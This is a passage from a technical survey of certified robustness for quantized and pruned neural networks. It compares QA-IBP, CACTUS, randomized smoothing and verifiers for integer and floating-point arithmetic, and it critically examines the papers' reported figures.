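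To train with these bounds, Lechner and colleagues use the straight-through estimator, a standard method in quantization-aware training. The forward pass rounds as the integer network would, and the backward pass treats rounding as if its derivative were 1, so the gradient passes through unchanged. Training keeps an unrounded copy of each weight and applies the updates to that copy, where small changes can add up. A weight of 0.6 is 38.4 steps of 1/64 and rounds to 38. If each update lowers it by 0.2 steps, the first four updates leave the integer weight at 38. The fifth takes the stored value to 37.4, and the integer weight drops to 37.

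The loss for one image is the sum, over the wrong classes i, of

max(0, upper bound on score i − lower bound on the correct score).

The loss becomes zero as soon as the two bounds are equal, but a certificate requires the correct class to have a strictly higher score. A network that gives every class the same score therefore has zero loss and certifies nothing. A reimplementation of the printed formula needs a small positive margin to rule out this solution.

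Integer arithmetic can also make robustness easier to achieve, in principle. Suppose that the points −2, 0 and 2 on a line belong to alternating classes, and that each should keep its class under every change smaller than 1. A continuous classifier cannot do this with a gap between the classes' scores, because its score would have to jump at −1, where the class changes. An integer network has no inputs between neighbouring values, and Lechner and colleagues prove that a robust one always exists for one-dimensional data with this spacing. Their construction memorises each permitted input separately, so it gives little indication of what training will produce on images.

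### QA-IBP at 8 bits

Lechner and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 8-bit weights and activations on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They compared their results with published figures for two earlier verifiers of integer networks, by Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) and by Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021). Radii are in pixel steps, so a radius of 4 means 4/255.

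| Method | MNIST, standard | MNIST, radius 1 | MNIST, radius 4 | Fashion-MNIST, standard | Fashion-MNIST, radius 1 | Fashion-MNIST, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 verifier | 97.1% | 92% | 0% | 85.6% | 44% | 0% |
| 2021 verifier | 97.1% | 99% (subset of images) | 53% | 85.6% | 76% | 36% |
| QA-IBP | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

The earlier studies verified smaller networks that had not been trained to be easy to verify, so the differences in the table reflect both training and verification. Training seems to account for most of the gain. Lechner and colleagues used a complete verifier with 20 seconds per image, but a single pass of interval bounds combined with an attack left only 3.5% of the MNIST images and 19.2% of the Fashion-MNIST images undecided at radius 4. The complete verifier lowered these shares by less than one percentage point.

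The MNIST result is less impressive when compared with other work on certified training. Radius 4 is about 0.016 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and most studies use 0.1 or 0.3. The training was also very long, at five million steps of 512 images each, or about 43,000 passes through MNIST.

### Why it failed on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the outcome depended on weight decay, a setting that pulls all weights towards zero during training.

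| Weight decay | Standard accuracy | Certified, radius 1 | Certified, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 0.00005 | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| 0.00001 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

With weak decay, the network classified well but had no certificates. Stronger decay restored some certificates, but standard accuracy fell to 40% or less. Larger networks, including ones for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, were also accurate but uncertifiable.

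Lechner and colleagues traced the failure to clipping. Suppose a hidden neuron has the value 100 on the unperturbed image, in a format that runs from 0 to 255. If its interval has half-width 200, the ends are −100 and 300, which clip to 0 and 255. A small change to the weights moves the unclipped ends but not the clipped ones, so the gradient is zero at both. The straight-through estimator doesn't help because it replaces the derivative of rounding but not that of clipping. Ordinary training of the same neuron still works because 100 is well inside the range. In a floating-point network, the neuron's value has no upper limit, so the gradient at 300 would not be lost.

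Training therefore receives no signal from the neurons whose intervals most need narrowing. Strong weight decay shrinks the weights, which keeps the intervals inside the range. This probably explains why it restored some certificates but lowered accuracy. Lechner and colleagues suggest formats whose range adapts to the intervals during training. Their own formats were fixed in advance, with activations in steps of 1/16 on CIFAR-10. Adapting the range also has a drawback, because a wider range at 8 bits would need coarser steps.

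Another possibility is to change the bound. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, enclose rounding and clipping together between two parallel sloping lines. For the neuron above, this puts the output at 0.72 times the input plus 36, give or take 36. Unlike the clipped interval from 0 to 255, this enclosure still depends on the neuron's input, so it would pass a gradient back. Debbas and colleagues use it to analyse finished networks. It is unclear whether it would help in training, especially as tighter relaxations have often made worse losses than plain intervals.

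### Training against the worst weight change

CACTUS prepares for quantization with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a technique that researchers first used to improve training against attacks. For each batch, Xu and Singh's method goes roughly as follows:

1. Use gradient ascent to look for a change Δ to the weights θ that raises the sum of the standard loss and the SABR loss, with no weight moving by more than η.
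2. Compute the loss of the network with weights θ + Δ.
3. Update θ to lower that loss, and discard Δ.

No step refers to a number format, so the same trained weights can be converted to 16-bit floating point (fp16) or 8-bit integers (int8). The justification is a short theorem. Let Q(θ) be the weights rounded to the nearest multiple of a step q, let L be the sum of the two losses, and let Δ* be the permitted change that truly maximises L(θ + Δ). If q/2 ≤ η, then

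L(θ + Δ*) ≥ L(Q(θ)).

*Proof.* Rounding moves each weight by at most q/2, so Q(θ) − θ is one of the permitted changes. The maximum over all permitted changes is therefore at least the value for Q(θ) − θ.

Xu and Singh require q ≤ η in the main text but q ≤ 2η in the appendix. The proof needs only q ≤ 2η, so the stricter condition is also valid. Neither condition covers clipped weights.

In the two-neuron network, the worst change can be worked out by hand. IBP's margin at (1, 1) is

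0.7·w1 + 0.7·w2 − 1.3·w3 − 0.7·w4,

where w1 to w4 are the weights 1.0, 0.3, 0.6 and −0.2. The most harmful change lowers w1 and w2 by η and raises w3 and w4 by η, which reduces the margin by 3.4η as long as no weight changes sign. For weights between −1 and 1, an 8-bit half-step is 1/255, or about 0.004. The margin can then fall by at most 0.013, from 0.27 to about 0.257, so rounding the weights to 8 bits cannot cost this input its certificate.

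That calculation gives a guarantee because it finds the true maximum and uses a sound bound, whereas CACTUS does neither. Its gradient ascent may miss the worst change, so the loss it finds can be lower than the quantized network's. The search is probably also brief, since training took only 23% longer than with SABR (365 minutes versus 296).

A bound on SABR's loss also does not certify a network, because that loss is not itself a sound bound and training lowers only its average over the training images. A sound IBP loss could provide a certificate at a given input. Cross-entropy below ln 2 (about 0.69) means that the correct score is higher than every other score, so if the largest IBP loss over all permitted weight changes were provably below ln 2 at that input, every network within η would be certified there.

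The theorem covers only changes to the weights, so it also leaves out errors from rounding activations. AWP may make a network more tolerant of these errors, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### A radius far larger than the rounding error

Xu and Singh set η to 0.25 in their main experiments, which is about 64 times the 8-bit half-step for weights between −1 and 1. In the two-neuron network, a change of this size turns the weights into 0.75, 0.05, 0.85 and 0.05. The scores at (1, 1) become 0.8 and 0.9, so the network misclassifies the image even without an attack on the input.

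The problem is worse for the network in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Most of its weights are in a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs per neuron. PyTorch, which Xu and Singh used, initialises the weights of such a layer between −0.0055 and 0.0055 by default. If training leaves them within 0.25 of zero, the permitted changes include one that sets the whole layer to zero. The network would then give every image the same scores, and its average loss over ten equally common classes would be at least ln 10, the loss from guessing. So even if the maximum were computed exactly, the theorem's upper bound at η = 0.25 would be too high to be useful.

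Yet the trained network reached 51.27% standard accuracy. Either gradient ascent must have found changes much less harmful than the worst ones, or the code must scale η in a way the paper doesn't mention, perhaps relative to the size of each layer's weights.

Xu and Singh tested four values of η on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The table gives standard and certified accuracy in per cent.

| Format | η = 0.1 | η = 0.25 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 |
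|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 53.47 / 36.27 | 51.27 / 32.65 | 50.87 / 28.50 | 21.25 / 15.42 |
| fp16 | 45.17 / 28.45 | 48.16 / 31.89 | 48.24 / 28.14 | 20.45 / 16.72 |
| int8 | 42.36 / 16.72 | 49.38 / 28.81 | 46.29 / 27.86 | 19.66 / 15.89 |

A larger η reduces the accuracy lost to quantization but also lowers the accuracy before quantization, and η = 0.25 is a reasonable compromise. Without quantization, the network trained with η = 0.1 is slightly better than SABR's. Training against small weight changes may therefore be worth trying even for networks that won't be quantized, although the gain of about one point could be chance.

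With η = 0.1, certified accuracy fell from 36.27% to 16.72% after int8 quantization, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. A radius of 0.1 is 25 times the half-step for weights between −1 and 1, and 8-bit rounding could move a weight by 0.1 only if the weights spanned a range of about 51. Either the gradient search missed the harmful directions, or most of the damage came from something other than rounded weights. A developer therefore can't simply calculate η from the step size and has to tune it on separate validation images. Xu and Singh apparently chose it from the same figures that they report as final results.

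### CACTUS, QA-IBP and SABR compared

The main comparison uses the seven-layer network from the pruning experiments. Xu and Singh reran QA-IBP on this network and quantized networks trained with SABR without first preparing them for quantization. Entries are standard and certified accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset, ε | Format | CACTUS | QA-IBP, rerun | SABR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Unquantized | 99.15 / 98.16 | 99.02 / 98.34 | 99.23 / 98.22 |
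| MNIST, 0.1 | fp16 | 98.89 / 97.33 | – | 96.14 / 81.12 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | int8 | 98.45 / 95.62 | 99.12 / 95.21 | 93.45 / 56.14 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Unquantized | 98.14 / 92.89 | 97.25 / 92.13 | 98.75 / 93.40 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | fp16 | 97.98 / 92.55 | – | 96.24 / 74.28 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | int8 | 96.07 / 92.01 | 95.67 / 91.24 | 88.25 / 15.23 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Unquantized | 75.78 / 60.73 | 71.25 / 58.26 | 79.21 / 62.83 |
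| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | fp16 | 74.65 / 58.27 | – | 67.18 / 31.25 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | int8 | 71.24 / 58.33 | 64.47 / 56.90 | 68.28 / 17.86 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Unquantized | 51.27 / 32.65 | 36.78 / 22.53 | 52.38 / 35.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | fp16 | 48.16 / 31.89 | – | 45.35 / 12.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | int8 | 49.38 / 28.81 | 32.57 / 20.75 | 42.18 / 1.12 |

At 8 bits, CACTUS has the highest certified accuracy in all four settings. In the hardest one, CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reaches 28.81%, compared with 20.75% for QA-IBP and 1.12% for SABR. In the other three, its lead over QA-IBP is between 0.4 and 1.4 points. Xu and Singh report no standard deviations for these experiments, so the smaller leads could be due to chance.

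CACTUS's lead over QA-IBP at 8/255 has little to do with quantization. Converting the networks to integer form lowered certified accuracy by 3.8 points for CACTUS and 1.8 for QA-IBP, so the lead shrank from 10.1 points to 8.1. The choice of loss may explain most of the difference, because CACTUS trains on SABR's loss, which usually gives higher accuracy than the ordinary IBP loss that QA-IBP uses. An obvious next step is to pass SABR's small boxes through the integer operations. Lechner and colleagues proposed adapting newer IBP methods such as SABR, but nobody seems to have published the result.

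It is also unclear how closely the rerun matches the original QA-IBP. In the original experiments, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 never exceeded 34.1%, even at radius 1, yet the rerun reached 56.90% at twice that radius. The clipping problem has evidently gone, perhaps because the seven-layer network's batch normalisation kept the intervals within range, or because the rerun omitted some of the integer operations. Xu and Singh say they used the original settings, but completing five million steps in their reported 312 minutes would require about 270 steps a second, with 512 images in each. The rerun almost certainly used far fewer steps.

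Xu and Singh also don't say whether "int8" means 8-bit weights alone or 8-bit activations as well. If the activations are also integers, the certificates are valid only if the verifier modelled their rounding.

### The unexplained drop at 16 bits

SABR's results under half precision (fp16) are the most surprising in the table. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, certified accuracy falls from 62.83% to 31.25%, and standard accuracy by 12 points. Half precision keeps 11 significant binary digits, so rounding changes a weight by at most one part in 2,048, or about 0.05% (apart from extremely small weights). Networks normally tolerate that without visible loss of accuracy. Xu and Singh do not explain the drop.

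Their own pruning results make it harder to believe that rounding the weights was the cause. Removing 70% of the weights in every layer left the same kind of SABR network with 73.31% standard and 57.27% certified accuracy. If rounding were the cause, changing each weight by at most 0.05% would have done more harm than removing 70% of them.

The CACTUS network with η = 0.1 also lost nearly 8 points of certified accuracy under fp16. Rounding to fp16 changes a weight between −1 and 1 by at most about 0.00024, which is about 400 times less than the changes the network was trained to tolerate.

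Running the verifier itself in half precision could produce poor bounds, but it would not explain the drop in standard accuracy. Rounding errors in sums over 32,768 inputs or a mistake in converting the network could also be responsible. In the int8 case, small weights may also have been rounded to zero. If the whole network used a single step of 2/255, this would happen to every weight with magnitude below 0.0039. That would be 71% of the large layer's weights if they were spread evenly between −0.0055 and 0.0055. Giving each layer its own step avoids this, but the paper doesn't specify which approach it used.

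The gains over SABR depend on the explanation. At 2/255 with int8, CACTUS leads SABR by 40 points of certified accuracy on the seven-layer network, but SABR did not collapse on the larger ResNet-18.

| Network and setting | Format | SABR | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | fp16 | 62.45 / 45.32 | 65.78 / 48.67 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | int8 | 58.67 / 41.23 | 62.34 / 44.78 |
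| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet, 4/255 | Unquantized | 32.45 / 18.67 | 31.78 / 18.23 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet, 4/255 | int8 | 29.34 / 16.45 | 30.78 / 17.34 |

Here CACTUS's certified accuracy is 0.9 to 3.6 points higher. On TinyImageNet, the SABR network, which was not trained for quantization, lost only 2.2 points with int8. These results are probably a better guide to what AWP can add, though they too lack standard deviations.

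Before adopting CACTUS for quantization, a developer should convert a SABR network to fp16 and check that its standard accuracy barely changes. If accuracy drops by several points, the conversion needs fixing before any comparison is useful. The next baseline to try is ordinary quantization-aware fine-tuning with the SABR loss, which the published comparison does not include.

### Sound bounds for a whole range of formats

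A calculation that is guaranteed to cover every rounding could replace AWP's search. *Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks* (Dang, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds the largest possible difference between a network and any of its quantized versions up to a chosen coarseness. The bounds cover rounded weights, inputs and activations. The problem is bilinear because unknown weights multiply unknown activations, so Dang and colleagues also derive a faster scheme based on interval bound propagation, which they use during training.

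The main idea of such a scheme fits in one line. If a layer's inputs have centre μ and half-widths ρ, and each weight may move by r, then a neuron's sum stays within

Σ |wⱼ|·ρⱼ + r · Σ (|μⱼ| + ρⱼ)

of its original centre, with both sums running over the neuron's inputs. The first term is ordinary IBP, and the second covers the weight changes. Every integer network within reach then has the same valid bound, which is what CACTUS's theorem would need for a certificate.

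The second term can be very large in wide layers. With 32,768 inputs whose sizes |μⱼ| + ρⱼ average 0.5, an 8-bit half-step of 1/255 adds about 64 to the half-width. A step fitted to weights between −0.0055 and 0.0055 adds only about 0.35. Sound training for quantization therefore depends heavily on giving each layer, or each channel, its own step. It also has to assume that the errors in thousands of weights all add up in the same direction, which almost never happens in practice. AWP provides no guarantee, but it can concentrate on the weight changes that its search finds.

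### Low-bit networks with statistical guarantees

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it needs no bounds on rounding or clipping. It certifies whichever quantized network it samples, even one with rounded activations. But the guarantee is statistical and covers perturbations measured in ℓ2 distance.

Standard smoothing adds Gaussian noise in floating point, which an integer-only chip cannot do. Rounding the noise beforehand would change its distribution and invalidate the usual proof. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) instead draws noise from a discrete Gaussian, which gives each grid point x a probability proportional to exp(−x²/2σ²). The paper proves a robustness guarantee for this noise and stores the inverse distribution function in a table, so prediction and certification need only integer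 operations. It uses quantization-aware training on images with the same discrete noise added.

Lin and colleagues report that 8-bit networks reach certified accuracy close to that of floating-point smoothing on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech-101, a set of larger photographs. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image on a desktop processor took 55.8 seconds instead of 194.4. Their formula for certified accuracy divides by the number of inputs on which the method did not abstain, not by the size of the test set. If they applied it as printed, their figures are higher than the usual definition would give.

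*ARQ* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) goes below 8 bits by giving layers different precisions. A reinforcement learning agent proposes a bit-width for the weights and activations of each layer, within a limit on total computation. The system quantizes the network, fine-tunes it briefly on noisy images, and uses randomized smoothing to measure its average certified radius. The agent's reward is the change in that average.

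On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 quantized to use as much computation as a uniform 4-bit network had an average certified radius of 0.724 at σ = 0.5, compared with 0.743 in floating point. The uniform 4-bit network reached 0.715 without a search, so much of the result comes from fine-tuning on noisy images. The search helped more on the smaller CIFAR-10 networks at about 3 bits, where the average radius at σ = 1 fell by 0.97%, compared with 3.43% for the best alternative method.

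The average radius can rise more from improvements on easy images than on hard ones. With σ = 1, raising the most likely class's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76 to an image's radius, while raising it from just below one half to 0.55 adds only 0.13, even though the second image gains its first certificate. A developer whose specification fixes ε should select by certified accuracy at that radius instead.

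Converting ℓ∞ radii to ℓ2 allows a rough comparison between smoothing and CACTUS. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so changing every one by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of √3072 × 2/255, or about 0.43, and changing every one by 8/255 gives about 1.74. At roughly 3 bits and σ = 0.5, Yang and colleagues certified 43.2% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 4.4% at 1.75, so smoothing guarantees at least those shares at ℓ∞ radii of 2/255 and 8/255. CACTUS reports 58.33% and 28.81% at those ℓ∞ radii with 8-bit networks, about 15 and 24 points higher.

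## Certifying the network after it is compressed

Compression-aware training produces a network that a verifier can probably certify, but the certificates have to come from running the verifier on the compressed network. They may not hold for the deployed network if the verifier is given slightly different weights or models different arithmetic from what the device performs.

### The procedure

1. Finish all pruning, rounding and fine-tuning, recompute any batch normalisation statistics, export the file that the device will load, and record its checksum. For a quantized network, the file has to include the scale factors and clipping ranges, because changing them changes the network.
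2. Write down the arithmetic: the number format of the weights, activations and running sums, the rounding rule and, for floating point, the hardware, software library and batch size.
3. Load the exported file into a verifier that models this arithmetic. Run some test images through both the verifier's copy and the device, and compare the scores. In integer arithmetic they should be identical.
4. Attack each correctly classified test input, then run the verifier on the inputs that survive, with a fixed time limit.
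5. Record each input as misclassified, broken, certified or undecided. Timeouts and crashes are undecided, and undecided inputs count as uncertified.

Any adversarial example should also be run on the device itself, because an attack on a real-valued copy of the network can find an input that the integer program classifies correctly.

### More bits do not always help

*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) showed that quantization can make a verified network vulnerable or a vulnerable network robust. A network can also be robust at one precision and vulnerable at a higher one, so the effect is not monotonic. On an MNIST classifier, verifiers for real-valued networks often gave wrong answers about the quantized versions, both missing vulnerabilities and reporting ones that did not exist.

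The two-neuron network shows the same behaviour. The input (1, −1.5) belongs to the second class, and the table gives the exact radius within which the prediction stays the same when only the weights are rounded.

| Weights rounded to multiples of | Prediction holds for every ε below | At ε = 0.385 |
|---|---|---|
| Not rounded | 0.389 | Robust |
| 1/128 | 0.391 | Robust |
| 1/32 | 0.379 | Vulnerable |
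| 1/8 | 0.429 | Robust |
| 1/4 | 0.250 | Vulnerable |

Steps of 1/8 happen to move the weights in favour of the correct class, while steps of 1/32 move them against it. Finer steps bring the radius closer to the original 0.389, but it can still be larger or smaller than that.

Coarser rounding still tends to do more harm. In QEBVerif, Zhang and colleagues compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a network and found that the 4-bit version had larger quantization errors and lost robustness as the radius grew. They suspect that fewer bits generally mean less robustness. That is compatible with the earlier result, since the tendency may not hold at a particular input. A certificate for the 4-bit version therefore doesn't cover the 8-bit version, even though the 8-bit version is closer to the original.

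### Floating-point programs

Floating-point programs also depart from real arithmetic because the computer rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. Between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵, the 32-bit format can represent only even integers, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ therefore gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. The programmer often doesn't control the order. *TAO* (2025) attributes variation in the outputs of deployed networks to sums that depend on the order of addition, to software that merges several operations into one, and to changes in scheduling.

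In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited this. They took a small convolutional MNIST network, added a neuron that computes such a sum, and connected it to a backdoor that makes the network misclassify almost everything. One version had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running in PyTorch on a GPU, had 0.11% accuracy when given images one at a time and 98.11% when given them in batches of ten.

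They then ran eight verifiers on these networks, including β-CROWN and MN-BaB, the tool behind SABR's original results. All eight missed the backdoor triggered by precision and the hardest of three backdoors triggered by the order of summation, although the latter never activated in any of the eight computing environments that Szász's group tried. The verifiers' bounds were correct for the real-valued network but didn't cover every output that a deployed program could produce.

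These networks were built to deceive, but Murray (*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, 2026) tested how much rounding matters in ordinary ones by searching for false certificates from a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. On three normally trained 32-bit networks, the search found them only at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. With 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the radii normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, the search found no false certificate for any test image.

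The result changed when Murray tampered with the MNIST network, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusting the output layer to cancel it. This makes almost no difference in real arithmetic, and accuracy stayed at 98.33%. In 32-bit arithmetic, the huge intermediate values caused large rounding errors, and the search refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates at a radius of 0.3. After a similar change to the CIFAR-10 network, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

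The risk therefore depends largely on who supplied the weights. If the developer trained the 32-bit network, a real-arithmetic certificate at a normal radius is very probably right, though it is not strictly a proof about the program. The certificate offers much less protection if the network came from an untrusted supplier.

A strict proof has to allow for rounding. Murray's method bounds how much the floating-point scores can differ from the real-valued ones anywhere in the region, and requires the margin to exceed that amount as well. This lowered the share of test images both correct and certified from 95.40% to 95.31% on MNIST, and from 35.95% to 27.52% on CIFAR-10. With GPUPoly, an older verifier that can also account for rounding, the share on the same CIFAR-10 network fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even in a setting that understated its rounding errors. GPUPoly's figures are for a somewhat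 smaller region. Murray's certifier so far handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and neither tool could certify anything at 16 bits.

The alternative is to fix the order of operations. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds hold for a deterministic program if the verifier adds numbers in the same order as the program, uses the same precision and accounts for rounding. Tools such as FPRev can recover the order a given system uses, and some libraries make that order reproducible, but *TAO* notes that reproducibility slows computation and takes engineering effort.

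### Integer programs and the CACTUS figures

Integer addition has no rounding, so the order of the additions doesn't matter as long as the running total fits in the available bits. The widest layer of the CIFAR-10 network in the CACTUS experiments adds up 32,768 products. If activations go up to 255 and weights up to 128 in magnitude, the total cannot exceed about 1.07 billion, which is within the 32-bit limit of 2.15 billion. Every device that follows the same rules for scaling, rounding and clipping will then give the same answer. The exact output of an integer network is therefore easier to determine than that of a floating-point network, provided that the verifier models those rules.

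The first tools to certify quantized networks used general-purpose logic solvers, which reason about every bit. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) made this faster by giving each variable only as many bits as it needs. According to Lechner and colleagues, the original tool by Giacobbe's group took over three hours on average per input for an 8-bit MNIST network, while the improved one took 90 seconds for a 6-bit network.

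Xu and Singh don't state which arithmetic they verified for the int8 results of CACTUS. They used α,β-CROWN, which Murray lists among the tools that assume real arithmetic. Unless Xu and Singh extended it, their figure of 28.81% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 applies to a network with rounded weights and unrounded activations. Anyone deploying the network on an integer-only chip would have to verify it again.

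An ordinary verifier can be adapted to handle rounding and clipping. Rounding down to a multiple of s lowers a value by between 0 and s, so the verifier can treat the result as the unrounded value minus an unknown amount in that range. Clipping a value z at an upper limit c is also easy to express with a ReLU, because min(z, c) equals c − ReLU(c − z). The bounds are sound but somewhat loose, because the verifier treats each rounding error as independent of the others.

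### QA-IBP's complete verifier

Besides their training method, Lechner and colleagues developed a complete verifier for integer networks that runs entirely on a GPU. Branch and bound usually splits on unstable neurons, but this verifier splits the input region:

1. Put the whole region on a list as a single box.
2. Take a box from the list and pass it through the integer network with interval bounds. If the correct class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound, the box is safe and needs no further work.
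3. If the bounds fail, run PGD inside the box. If it finds an adversarial example, stop and report the input as vulnerable.
4. If the attack fails too, cut the box in half along its widest coordinate and put both halves on the list.
5. Repeat from step 2. If the list becomes empty, the network is robust on the whole region.

Splitting helps on the two-neuron network with the weights −0.2 and 0.3 removed, where y1 = x1 and y2 = 0.6·x1. With x1 between 0.7 and 1.3, the interval bound on the margin is 0.70 − 0.78 = −0.08, so the first attempt at certification fails. Splitting the range at 1.0 gives bounds of 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 for the lower half and 1.00 − 0.78 = 0.22 for the upper half. Both are positive, so one split certifies the input. Splitting on x2 would not change the bound, because neither output depends on x2.

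The procedure must end because an integer network has only finitely many inputs in the region. Every split produces boxes with fewer points, so splitting stops at the latest when each box holds a single point. The interval bounds are exact for such a box, so the verifier can tell whether its point is adversarial.

The printed algorithm does not handle some ties at single points. If two classes tie at a point and the tie-breaking rule picks the correct one, the point is not adversarial, but it still fails the bounds test, which requires a strictly higher score. The next step would be to split a box that contains only that point, which is impossible. An implementation should apply the tie-breaking rule directly to single points.

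The guarantee of an answer has little practical value because reaching one can take too long. At a radius of 4 pixel steps, each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels can take up to nine values, so the region may contain 9⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 749 digits. Halving every pixel's range once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Lechner and colleagues therefore stop after 20 seconds per image. The table compares the share of images this leaves undecided with the share left undecided by a single pass of interval bounds plus an attack.

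| Dataset and radius | Undecided after bounds and attack alone | Undecided after splitting for up to 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| MNIST, 4 | 3.51% | 3.47% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 3.96% | 3.93% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 | 19.23% | 18.51% |

Input splitting settled at most 72 more images in test sets of 10,000. The networks were fairly large for integer verification (the convolutional layers of the MNIST network have about 3 million weights), but on a network of that size without certified training, splitting would probably run out of time on nearly every image.

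### Reusing an old proof

A developer who has to certify many compressed versions of a network can save some work by reusing parts of the original network's proof. FANC (2022), the first of two tools that Ugare and colleagues built for this, uses templates, which are shapes at an intermediate layer that provably lead to the correct class. FANC adapts the templates to the compressed network and checks them again. The verifier then only has to follow an input region to that layer and show that the result fits inside a template. This made the verifier DeepZ up to 4.1 times as fast on pruned and quantized image classifiers. Templates help most when many regions can share one, such as when an attacker can place a patch anywhere on the same image.

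The second tool, IVAN (2023), reuses the tree of splits from the original network's branch-and-bound proof. It starts from the cases that proof ended with and computes new bounds for them using the compressed weights. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as verifying the compressed network from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

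Skipping the intermediate cases can save only about half the work, because a tree with n final cases has n − 1 intermediate ones. The rest of the gain comes from dropping splits that did little to tighten the bounds. Since every final case gets a new bound, an unsuitable old tree can waste time but can't produce a false certificate. The method helps less after heavy compression, when the proof may depend on different neurons than it did for the original network.

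### Bounding the difference between two networks

Inheriting a certificate through the margin test requires a tight bound on how much compression changes the outputs. Bounding each network separately and subtracting the results gives a loose bound. In the two-neuron network at (1, 1), y2 ranges from 0.16 to 0.64 before the weight −0.2 is removed and from 0.42 to 0.78 afterwards. Subtracting these intervals puts the change between −0.22 and 0.62, but the actual change is 0.2·x2, which lies between 0.14 and 0.26.

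Difference verifiers such as ReluDiff and NeuroDiff avoid this by following the difference itself through both networks. Let W and W′ be the original and compressed weights of a layer, z the original activations entering it, and δ the difference between the two networks' activations at that point. The difference after the linear step is

(W − W′)z + W′δ,

plus any difference between the biases. A ReLU then turns a difference of δ into ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − δ), which always lies between 0 and δ, so it never enlarges the difference. NeuroDiff encloses this expression between straight lines, which makes it more precise than ReluDiff.

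This proves that the two networks' outputs differ by at most a stated amount on every input in the region. The method works well when W − W′ is small, as with fine quantization, and poorly when pruning removes most of the weights. It also assumes that both networks run in real arithmetic, as Murray points out, so the rounding of activations must be handled separately.

Bounds that take less computation can be applied to much larger networks, but they may prove less than the word "certificate" suggests. *T3C* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) attaches a "consistency certificate" to compressed ImageNet classifiers such as ResNet-50. For each layer, the method multiplies the size of the weight change, the size of the incoming activations and an estimate of how much the later layers amplify a change, then adds up the products. The activations come from a set of calibration images, so the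 bound doesn't cover the other inputs around each image.

Lamaakal and colleagues estimate the amplification and the size of the weight change by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. Their estimates can therefore be too low, even on the calibration images. This includes the single-iteration estimate of the weight change, which they describe as an upper bound. The resulting figure may be a useful warning sign when choosing a compression level, but it can't replace the bound that the margin test needs.

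### One proof for all nearby weights

If the final number format is still unknown, a verifier can treat the weights as unknown and look for one proof that covers every network whose weights are all within r of the original values. In the two-neuron network, moving every weight by up to r lowers IBP's margin of 0.27 at (1, 1) by at most 3.4r, so the proof works for every r below 0.079. Subtracting the coefficients of the two scores before taking the worst case, as CROWN does, raises the limit to 0.2175.

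If weights lie between −1 and 1 and the quantization levels are evenly spaced, 4-bit rounding moves a weight by at most 0.067 and 3-bit rounding by at most 0.143. IBP's proof therefore covers every format with 4 or more bits, and the tighter proof also covers 3-bit weights. At 2 bits, a weight can move by up to 0.333, and neither proof applies.

When the possible formats are known, the bound can be improved by letting each weight vary only over the range of values it can round to. With steps of 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, 1/64 and 1/128, the weight 0.3 always rounds to a value between 0.25 and 0.3125, 0.6 to one between 0.594 and 0.625, and −0.2 to one between −0.25 and −0.1875. The weight 1.0 doesn't change. IBP's margin over these ranges is 0.19, compared with 0.06 if every weight may move by up to 1/16, half the largest step. One proof covers all five formats, but with so few, verifying each separately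 would usually certify more inputs.

The main obstacle is again the width of the layers. With tens of thousands of inputs per neuron, a proof over all nearby weights will probably fail unless the rounding steps are very fine.

### SimCert's probabilistic guarantee

SimCert, which Li and colleagues introduced in March 2026, extends difference verification to networks of different shapes by replacing each removed neuron with a dummy that always outputs zero. Its probabilistic guarantee assumes that the input's coordinates vary randomly and independently.

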